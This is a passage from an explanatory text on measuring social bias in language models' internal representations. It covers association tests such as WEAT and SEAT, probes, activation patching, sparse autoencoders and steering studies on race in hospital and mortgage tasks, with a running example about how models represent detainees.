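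The experiment that would answer the question directly has to keep the group and the facts the same and vary only the style. A researcher could start with fact sheets about several thousand invented detainees, recording what happened to each person, who decided it and how the person responded. Writers would turn every sheet into two documents. For example, the same event might become:

> The detainee was moved to Unit C on Tuesday and made one telephone call.

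> On Tuesday two officers moved Samir, a detainee, to Unit C, and he rang his sister.

The researcher would add the impersonal documents to one copy of an ordinary training dataset and the personal documents to another, then train models on each copy.

The example shows why the condition of "the same facts" is hard to meet. The second sentence mentions the officers and the sister, and the first leaves them out. Leaving people out is a large part of what makes text impersonal, so requiring both versions to contain identical information would remove some of the style under study. One solution is to train a third set of models on impersonal documents that name everyone involved. Comparing all three sets would help separate the effect of omission from the effect of wording.

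Word frequency is another difficulty, because personal writing such as the letter from Samir's sister seldom uses the word "detainee". For a fair comparison, the word would have to appear equally often in both versions, perhaps in a standard heading. That makes the personal documents a little less natural, but otherwise the researcher would be comparing a common word with a rare one.

To help identify register effects, the researcher could also write about a second group, such as planning applicants, in both styles. If impersonal writing moved "detainee" and "applicant" equally far towards "processed" and "pending", the cause would be the kind of document. If it also moved "detainee", but not "applicant", towards "threat", the style would be interacting with something specific to detainees. People should write or at least check a good share of the documents, because a language model might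 add its own stereotypes.

The researcher would also need several seeds for each style. If scores varied as much as those for physical appearance did, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, comparing five models per style would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about twelve points. Ten models per style would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about eight. A longer test would also help, since the overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across seeds.

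Even a clear result would show only that impersonal style can cause bias in small models trained on a deliberately large share of it. How much it contributes to a commercial model's bias would still depend on how much of that model's training text about detainees is official. But the compute required is no longer a good reason not to run the experiment. At 30 GPU-hours per run, ten models of the size Trhlik and colleagues used would take about 300 GPU-hours, less than training BERT once.

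## Measuring group associations in a model's internal vectors

Any experiment on writing style needs a way to score what a model has learned about a word such as "detainee". Asking the model questions would test only its answers, so many researchers compare its internal vectors instead. Most of their methods are based on a test for fixed word embeddings, where the score is easiest to interpret.

### Cosine similarity and the association test

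The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. *Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

|u| is the length of the vector u, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

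In the earlier example, "detainee" and "applicant" would have a high cosine similarity, because the same official vocabulary surrounds both.

The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), uses two sets of *target words*, usually for two groups, and two sets of *attribute words*. Each target word w gets a score:

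> s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to attribute set A − mean cosine similarity of w to attribute set B

In an invented example, set A contains bureaucratic words such as "processed" and "pending", and set B contains personal words such as "rang" and "sister". "Detainee" has a mean similarity of 0.60 to the bureaucratic words and 0.30 to the personal ones, so its score is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. "Resident" has mean similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its score is −0.10. The gap between the two words is 0.40. It measures only the difference between their scores, so it would be the same if "detainee" scored 0 and "resident" scored −0.40.

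One pair of words could differ by chance, so the full test uses several words per group. Suppose "detainee", "deportee" and "prisoner" score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, while "resident", "neighbour" and "tenant" score −0.10, −0.05 and 0. The group averages are 0.25 and −0.05. The *effect size*, d, is the difference between these averages divided by the standard deviation of all six scores. Here d is 0.30 divided by 0.17, or about 1.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

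A *permutation test* then checks how many of the possible divisions of the same words produce a gap at least as large. There are 20 ways to divide six words into two labelled groups of three. Only the real division gives a gap as large as 0.30, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05, which is the smallest possible with three words per group. Six words per group allow 924 divisions and eight allow 12,870, so larger groups can give smaller p-values.

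These numbers are easy to over-interpret. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and it would still be 1.8 if every score were a tenth as large. The p-value concerns the choice of words, because the "subjects" of the test are words rather than people, as Caliskan and colleagues point out.

### What the original test found

WEAT imitates the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People tend to respond faster when they find the concepts similar, as with flowers and pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on word vectors built with GloVe from co-occurrence counts in 840 billion tokens of web text. All ten results were statistically significant and in the same direction as earlier findings about people.

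| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Mental and physical disease | Temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |

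The two columns of effect sizes are not directly comparable, because one describes people's reactions and the other describes words. The researchers had to drop some African American names because they appeared too rarely in the text, an early sign of the frequency problem that van Loon and colleagues later found in word2vec.

In the same study, the more strongly an occupation's vector was associated with female words, the higher the share of women in that occupation tended to be (a correlation of 0.90 across 50 US occupations). A high association score can therefore reflect a prejudice or a fact.

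The disease test comes closest to covering a group that people know through institutions, but its words describe illnesses rather than patients. Most of the other tests about groups of people use pleasant and unpleasant words, which would be a poor choice for studying case files because text can depersonalise people without being hostile. Bureaucratic and personal words, as in the invented example, would work better.

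### When the vector depends on the sentence

A modern model's vector for "detainee" depends on the sentence the word is in, the layer being read and the token being read. A researcher must choose all three before running an association test.

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into simple templates meant to add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here", then compared the vectors for whole sentences. They called this version the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

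Some of the results made little sense. In BERT, the test for associating men with maths and women with the arts had a p-value of 0.00001, but the p-value was 0.14 when science replaced maths, though the stereotype is much the same. Three tests of racial bias used progressively shorter word lists, which should give weaker evidence and so higher p-values. In an older model called ELMo, the p-values instead fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

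May and colleagues suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might not suit these models. They also doubted that a model treats each word list as a single coherent concept. They warned that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

Part of the explanation was a coding error. Husse and Spitz (2022) found in *Mind Your Bias* that the program had retrieved ELMo's vectors for characters instead of tokens. After they corrected this, the effect size for male and female names with career and family words went from −0.38 to 1.38. A second team had reused the faulty code. Even with the corrected code, the sentence test gave a consistently significant result across five models only for flowers and insects.

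Using only the target word's vector keeps the rest of the sentence from diluting it, although the context still affects that vector. Guo and Caliskan take another approach that uses many natural sentences. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes their method as drawing 10,000 random Reddit sentences for each word, calculating effect sizes for many combinations of contexts, and averaging them with more weight on the precise ones. Husse and Spitz reproduced the results closely, but nearly every result was significant, perhaps because so large a sample can make small differences significant. They attribute two reversed signs in GPT-2 to a difference in the word lists, since they used full phrases such as "fried chicken" where the original study had shortened them to "chicken".

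Choosing sentences about detainees also means choosing a register. Reddit users presumably mention detainees mostly when discussing the news, so their sentences would give a different vector from sentences in case notes. A researcher could therefore draw the sentences for "detainee" and "resident" from the same kind of document, then repeat the test with another kind.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

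In many contextual models, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven models. The average cosine similarity between two vectors was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2. By this measure, nearly any two words in GPT-2 are almost identical, so a few directions with large variation can obscure differences in meaning. The WEAT effect size does not reveal this problem because it is the same whether the gaps in similarity are large or tiny.

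The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average vector from each vector and rescaling the results so that they varied equally in every direction. On one standard test, this raised the correlation between GPT-2's similarities and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. The correlation fell slightly for word2vec, which had little to correct.

Ono and colleagues then ran the ten original association tests on all seven models, before and after the correction. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance, eight of them on tests of racial bias, and 10 gained it. In GPT-2's raw vectors, weapons had seemed more closely linked to pleasantness than musical instruments were (effect size −0.87), and the correction reversed this (1.05). On the disease test, GPT-2's effect size went from −0.01 to 1.55. An uncorrected score can therefore be too high or too low, and it isn't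 yet clear what determines the direction of the error.

Another solution is to train a classifier to find the direction in a model's internal vectors that best separates pleasant from unpleasant words, as Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) did in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, words' positions along this direction correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.56 for cosine similarity.

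They then placed the word "person" at the end of sentences describing someone's age, class, religion and so on, and measured how changing one description moved the vector for "person". Across five models, the average effect size was 0.60 for "cisgender" against "transgender" and 0.48 for "affluent" against "destitute". Because the vector measured is always the one for "person", a rare group name affects the result only through its influence on that word. This may reduce distortions from word frequency but would not remove them.

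### BiasLens: comparing concept directions

Many ideas have no single word that captures them. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduced BiasLens, which represents a concept by a direction learned from whole sentences. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about a concept, such as "doctor". A classifier at each layer of the model under study learns to separate these from 150 random pieces of web text, using the hidden state of the last token. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction.
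2. The program gives the model a short neutral prompt and pushes its hidden states along that direction until the classifiers are at least 99.9% confident that the concept is present. It passes the final hidden states from before and after the push through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits them into more interpretable components. The difference between the two results is the concept's vector.
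3. The bias score is the absolute difference between two cosine similarities, for instance between "doctor" and "male" and between "doctor" and "female".

The method needs no labelled test set, but its validation is limited. Gao and colleagues took six concepts from restaurant and film reviews, such as food and acting, and ranked them by how strongly each leaned towards positive or negative sentiment. They compared this ranking with those from four measures of how evenly the model classified reviews. They also compared BiasLens with SEAT on gender and occupation. The table shows the rank correlations.

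| Model | Difference in F1 (a measure of accuracy) | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

With only six concepts, a correlation of 0.94 means the rankings match except for one swap of neighbours. Llama's correlation of −0.94 means the rankings are almost exactly opposite. The output measures also give conflicting rankings on Llama, so no method, including BiasLens, could agree with all of them. But the researchers chose different prompts for different models, and none of the six concepts is a social group.

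The paper also applies BiasLens to medical concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, the score for "mental illness" was 0.086 between rich and poor, 0.044 between public and private insurance, and 0.008 between native and non-native people. Because the score is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether mental illness lies closer to rich or to poor. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

If GPT-4o's sentences about detainees read like official reports, the direction for "detainee" would partly reflect the style of official prose. A researcher could test for this by using sentences about detainees in several registers and measuring how much the direction changes.

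### Comparing two models on the same sentences

If a researcher trains one model on case files and another on personal accounts, the models' raw vectors are hard to compare, because training can distort the whole vector space. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare them despite this distortion.

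The method uses fixed sets of short sentences. It has 50 neutral sentences for each group, such as "Immigrants go to the park", and shared sets of 100 positive sentences, 100 negative ones and 1,000 neutral *anchor* sentences. Each model converts every sentence into a vector by averaging its final-layer hidden states. That vector is then replaced with a list of the sentence's cosine similarities to the 1,000 anchors. Because the anchors are the same for both models, the lists are comparable even if the underlying vectors are not.

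The program measures how much closer a group's vectors are to those of the positive sentences than to those of the negative ones. It does this for a reference model and for the model under investigation, then subtracts the reference model's result from the other. A negative difference means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences, relative to the positive ones.

Jeliński and colleagues tested the method on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, training one version of each on harmless data and another on harmful data. They blended the two versions of each model in different proportions and compared the internal shifts with three tests of biased or toxic output. The correlation was significant in 15 of 18 settings and reached −0.84, where a negative sign means that the internal and external measures agree. When used to pick out models whose output bias had increased, the internal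 shift scored between 0.65 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the smallest model, gave the weakest results.

The method also worked on 21 versions of Llama trained separately on different mixtures, with a correlation of −0.87 on a stereotype test. Most of that correlation came from the difference between models trained with no harmful data and those trained with some; among the latter, it was only −0.22. Jeliński and colleagues conclude that the method detects when a model as a whole has become more biased but does not identify which groups are affected.

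One of their checks involved passive voice, which is common in depersonalised text. They rewrote the neutral sentences about groups in the passive, and detection barely changed (0.91 against 0.89). This shows that the method is robust, but it doesn't rule out harm from passive voice, because both models received the same passive sentences and an effect equally strong in both would cancel out. A researcher could look for such an effect by comparing active and passive sentences within one model.

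This method would suit a cheaper version of the missing experiment, in which researchers train copies of one model, each on a different style of document. The reference can be another trained version instead of the original model, since the correlation also held for that comparison in 8 of 9 settings. Bureaucratic and personal sentences could replace the negative and positive ones, though nobody has validated the method for that purpose. The method's weakness at identifying affected groups would be a serious limitation, since the experiment is about one particular group.

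### Probes and what their accuracy means

An association test measures distances that already exist among the vectors, whereas a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property in them. The researcher collects hidden states from many passages, labels each one, and trains the probe on most of them. The probe's accuracy is the share of the remaining passages that it labels correctly.

Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the earlier invented figures, 900 of 1,000 "detainee" windows came from institutional text, compared with 100 of 1,000 "resident" windows. Suppose a researcher replaces both words with "person" and trains a probe to tell which group each window is about. The probe could be right 90% of the time by detecting only whether the text is institutional, and nothing specific to detainees.

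A probe can also memorise its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors. To test for memorisation, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

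| Probe | Accuracy on part of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| The same network with a much narrower middle layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could owe much of its accuracy to memorising words. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

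*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks create an unnatural task, in which "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on random labels, although other evidence suggested that it was the most selective of those tested. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents them as a baseline for judging probes.

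Researchers can also design a control to rule out a specific explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

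The same design would work for register. A researcher could shuffle the labels "detainee" and "resident" among the institutional passages, and separately among the ordinary ones. With the invented figures, a control probe could still reach 90% from the kind of document alone. If the real probe also reached 90%, its accuracy would not be evidence of anything beyond register. If it reached 97%, something else, such as a difference in topic, would have to explain the extra seven points.

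Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and its training does not depend on what the model's later layers do with that information. To find out whether the information affects the output, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

### Which groups the tests cover

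Research has concentrated on a few groups. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) ran 92 association tests: 34 on gender, 31 on race, 21 on combinations of identities, and only six on disability or age. Later studies cover more groups.

| Study | Closest it comes to a group known mainly through institutions |
|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | Mental illness, as a disease |
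| Husse and Spitz | Disabled people |
| Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues | People described as "destitute" |
| Gao and colleagues | Mental illness, and patients with public insurance |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Immigrants, poor people and physically disabled people, among 24 groups |

None of these studies specifically measures associations with prisoners, detainees, asylum seekers, psychiatric patients or homeless people. Ono and colleagues cite work that applies association tests to clinical notes, legal opinions and court proceedings, so researchers have at least used the method on institutional text.

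The disability test in *Mind Your Bias* compares two ways of referring to the same people. One set of target phrases follows guidelines on how to mention disability, and the other goes against them. The attribute words are positive and negative traits. In the sentence version of the test, the effect size ranged from 0.47 in ELMo to −0.30 in GPT-2, so there is no clear sign that the recommended wording improves the association. A similar test could compare "detainee" with "person in detention".

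Adapting these tests to detainees would raise practical problems. May and colleagues found significant associations more often with first names than with terms for groups, but no first name marks someone as a detainee. A permutation test also needs several words for the same group. "Prisoner", "inmate", "internee" and "convict" differ in legal meaning and register, so they may not form the single concept that the test assumes.

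Researchers also need access to a model's internal vectors, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not provide. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) avoid this requirement by asking a model which words it associates with a cue and building a network from the answers. They applied the method to gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party. Researchers could easily add "detainee" as a cue, and the method lets them compare a model's associations directly with people's. But the answers are still outputs, which post-training may have altered.

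## Changing internal states to test whether they matter

A probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe detects, so several studies have changed hidden states partway through a run and checked the effect on the output. These studies tested race, gender, profession or disability, and three used hospital records. Nobody appears to have run such a test for detainees, asylum seekers or homeless people.

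### Activation patching

*Activation patching* means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another. Yahia and colleagues used it to trace stereotyped preferences in four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They took StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession, and ran each pair three times:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes both sentences normally. The score is the log-probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of its counterpart, adjusted for length.
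2. In the *corrupted run*, the researchers add random noise to the vector for the group's name, which makes it hard for the model to tell whom the sentence is about.
3. In the *patched run*, the noise stays, but the researchers restore the hidden state for one token at one layer to its value from the clean run.

The *normalised indirect effect* measures how much of the lost preference comes back:

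> effect = (restored score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

An effect of 1 means restoring this one state brings back everything the noise removed, and 0 means it brings back nothing. For example, OLMo 2 1B had a clean score of 0.241 on the gender sentences, and the noise lowered it to 0.145. Restoring the state for the group's name after the first layer had an effect of 0.70, which puts the restored score at about 0.21.

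How much a restored state matters also depends on how much of the preference the noise removed. In this example the noise removed 40%, and the restored state accounts for 70% of that, or 28% of the original preference. The other 60% remained despite the noise, and some of it may reflect only how common the words are, whatever group the sentence names. Across the four base models and three kinds of bias, the noise removed between 29% and 85% of the preference.

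The same kind of stereotype can also depend on different layers in different models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. For gender stereotypes in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the first few MLP layers at the group's name had an effect of 0.59, while restoring the attention layers had an effect of 0.01. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, each had an effect of more than 0.7.

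Post-training left this causal pattern largely in place. In the three models that had a post-trained version, the effect at each layer changed by at most 0.17. Yahia and colleagues also copied clean states from each base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the group's name in the first layer, the copied states worked almost exactly as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 0.024. The strength of the preferences changed a little, by between −8.9% and +14.1%.

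This result fits the stable bias scores that the same team found after post-training, but it may reflect these small models more than post-training in general. Post-training hardly changed their weights, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.987 between matching sets of weights before and after, so the states were likely to stay interchangeable. Heavier post-training could change the states more.

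Adding noise to the model's internal state for "detainee" would remove all the information it holds about the word, including its register, so the test could not separate a register effect from a stereotype. Replacing that state with the state for another word would be more informative. A researcher could run the same case-file sentence once with "detainee" and once with "applicant", then copy the state for one word into the other run. Both words belong to official prose, so if the replacement changed the probability of "threat", their shared register could not be the reason.

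In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a similar swap on hospital records. They gave OLMo 7B Instruct 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. To assign a race without editing the summary, they copied in the hidden state for "Black" or "White" from a short sentence such as "The patient is Black." The model predicted depression 8.25 percentage points more often with the state for "Black", averaged over four wordings of the question. When the researchers stated the patient's race instead, the gap was 4.3 points in the same direction.

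Race was harder to control than gender. When the model invented patients with a given illness, changing a single layer could switch every patient's gender. For race, changing one layer had a weaker effect, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out across layers. Ahsan and colleagues often had to multiply the copied states by two or more to get much effect.

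An internal state can also carry a group attribute that the text never mentions. In one experiment, researchers copied the state for "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, into unfinished sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers. The model wrote "he" instead of "she" in 25 of 26 sentences. By analogy, the state for "pending removal" might carry the idea of detention into a sentence that never uses the word "detainee".

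### Sparse autoencoders

Patching replaces a whole hidden state, with everything it contains. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate small network that tries to split the state into parts that researchers can change one at a time. Its first half, the encoder, converts the hidden state into a much longer list of numbers called *latents*, most of which are zero for any given token. Its second half, the decoder, gives each latent a fixed direction and adds these directions up, in proportion to how active each latent is:

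> hidden state ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here z₁ is the activity of the first latent, d₁ is its direction, and b is a constant. The SAE is trained to rebuild the hidden state accurately with few active latents. To change one latent, a researcher edits its activity, rebuilds the hidden state and passes it to the rest of the model.

Training doesn't label latents with concepts, so researchers infer what a latent represents by reading the passages in which it is most active, often with help from another language model. Their answer depends on which passages they read. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked at a latent in Gemma 2 2B that a public database describes as referring to vehicle maintenance and repairs. In hospital notes, it responded to heart valve replacements. Another latent, supposedly about highway development, responded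 to words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions based on hospital notes.

A latent that seems to represent "imprisonment" on ordinary web pages could respond to any official transfer when tested on case files, which matters for any study of institutional text.

### A latent for Black identity in hospital records

Ahsan and Wallace studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B using discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They selected adult patients recorded as Black or white and trained a probe to predict race from about 16,000 latents in each model's middle layer. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe usually had to use other information.

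In both models, the most predictive latent represented African American identity. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, this latent is more active in the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance. It responds strongly to "Black" and "African American". It also responds to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are comparatively common among Black patients, and to incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. The researchers found a similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

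They then used *steering* to test whether the latent affects the models' answers. Steering means pushing a hidden state along a chosen direction, in this case by making the latent more active. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and prompted them to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why.

| Model | Identity strengthened | Change in share judged at risk | Answers that gave this race |
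|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model's answer before steering was that nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, its output gave the patient's race as African American and the answer became yes, with stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication listed as reasons. An auditor who relied on the written explanation would have missed the latent's influence.

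The size of these changes is weak evidence of how much a patient's race normally matters to the model. Using a separate sample of 100 summaries, Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to *perplexity*, a measure of how unnatural the text had become. The changes therefore show how far the latent can shift the model's answers while the text still reads well.

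The comparison with white identity is also weak. The researchers found no latent in the middle layers that responded only to white people, because the candidates also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". They instead used latents from later layers, where steering has fewer remaining layers through which to affect the answer. In the larger model, they also used a steering factor 15 times as high for white identity as for Black identity. They report no test of steering randomly chosen latents, which would show how often strong steering of any kind produces a "yes".

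Another problem is that the latent responds to jail and gunshot wounds as well as race, so strengthening it may signal to the model both that the patient is Black and that the patient has a violent history. The experiment shows that this mixture as a whole affects the answer.

### What happens when researchers remove the latent

Steering shows that a latent can change an answer, but the latent may play little part in the model's unsteered answers. Removing it is a better test of its normal role. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented 500 patients with a given condition. They compared setting the latent to zero with instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

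| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removal worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The results were much weaker on realistic tasks, in which the models had to judge a particular patient from a note or decide whether to prescribe a painkiller. The researchers presented each case twice, once with a Black patient and once with a white one, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" over "no". All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial gap. In the painkiller task, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

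For these tasks, removing every latent that could be found for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, left the racial gap unchanged in three of the five cases. In the other two it fell only slightly, from 0.51 to about 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to about 0.15 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing latents from five layers at once did no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse.

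The models clearly used race in these tasks, since the two versions of each case differed in race. They must have used it largely through parts of the hidden states that the removed latents did not capture. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed in complex tasks and entangled with medical concepts, in which case removing it would also damage the models' medical knowledge.

### Which explanation the evidence supports

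The link between Black identity and belligerence could come from any of the four sources described at the start: measurement artefact, register, real rates or a stereotype. A pure measurement artefact is less likely here than for an association score, because changing the latent changed the model's answers. But without a comparison with random latents, some of the effect could still come from steering itself.

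The style of hospital notes cannot explain the result, since notes about Black and white patients share it. But the formal label "African American" could have a subtler register effect. It is common in official statistics and medical papers, where words like "incarceration" and "cocaine" are also common, and it could pick up those associations as "detainee" picks up "processed". If so, a latent for white identity should have had a similar effect, since "Caucasian" is just as formal, but it had almost none. This would be a good argument against a register effect if the two latents were properly comparable.

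Real rates probably explain part of what the latent responds to, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But they don't explain the answers about belligerence well, because Ahsan and Wallace cite no evidence that Black patients are more often belligerent, and the model already had a note about the individual patient.

A stereotype linking Black people with violence is therefore the most plausible explanation, though the experiment does not establish it. This explanation fits the earlier example in which SciBERT predicted prison for a violent Black patient and hospital for a violent white patient. The researchers had not trained the model on the hospital notes in either case, so the association must have come from other text. Police reports, court rulings, news and fiction may have contributed, but neither study identifies the source.

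### Equal decisions from unequal internal states

In the belligerence test, researchers steered the model without first checking whether it treated Black and white patients differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, began with a model, Gemma 3 12B, whose decisions looked fair. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for it to approve or deny. The applications in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and white Americans in the other.

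The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, as one would expect by chance. The approval rate rose with credit score, so the model was not answering at random. An audit of its decisions would have found no racial bias.

Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's hidden state for the white name from that for the Black name in each pair, then averaged the differences. The length of this average difference grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even near its peak, it was only around 1% of the length of the hidden states.

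They then added multiples of this difference to the hidden states for 100 pairs of applications. Between layers 18 and 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all of the 32 approvals for white applicants into denials. Pushing the other way, towards white names, turned few approvals for Black applicants into denials. Neither push turned many denials into approvals.

Damage to the model's hidden states would not by itself explain this asymmetry, because the two pushes were equally strong and both should then have caused denials. The meaning of the direction is less clear. If the model simply stereotyped Black applicants as bad risks, pushing towards white names should have helped at least some denied applicants, but it did not. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering had most effect on applicants with Black names. An anti-Black stereotype does not obviously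 explain both results.

Tripathy and Buckmann also tested whether steering with any difference between names would have the same effect. When they steered with the average difference between names within one racial group, far fewer decisions flipped. But these within-group differences were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the model's internal state less. A fairer comparison would use steering vectors of equal length.

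The same issue affects a second experiment. Steering in the late layers of Gemma had little effect, so the researchers took the racial difference from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. This flipped decisions even more effectively than adding layer 24's own difference, and they concluded that the model keeps amplifying information about race while learning to ignore it. But the later differences are much longer, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The result shows that the late layers contain something that can affect decisions, but the stronger effect may only be due to the greater length.

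Tripathy and Buckmann used SAEs to search four layers of this model but did not find a latent for race. Ahsan and Wallace had found one easily, possibly because their notes sometimes stated race in words, whereas the mortgage applications only implied it through names. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many latents or that their SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, were too small.

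An equivalent test for detainees would need two versions of an application that differ only in whether the applicant has been detained. Unlike a name, detention might be legally or financially relevant, so unequal decisions would not necessarily show bias.

### When a model fails to recognise a group

Tripathy and Buckmann's work suggests that a model can retain information about race while making even-handed decisions. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, that post-training seems to make a model less likely to recognise that a question concerns race.

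One study compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts. In the explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed with statements, such as one linking "black" with "revolver". In the implicit prompts, it had to match "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet". Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model should score about 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

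Sun and colleagues then used patching to examine how the smaller Llama 3 8B interprets "black" and "white". They copied the words' hidden states from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a blanked-out word refers to race or colour. They measured how much the copied state raised the probability of each answer, then subtracted the result for race from the result for colour. The difference was 0.188 in the post-trained model, so the copied states favoured colour. In the base model it was −0.022, close to neutral. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the difference in the post-trained model was −0.345, so it could still recognise race when the context made it clear.

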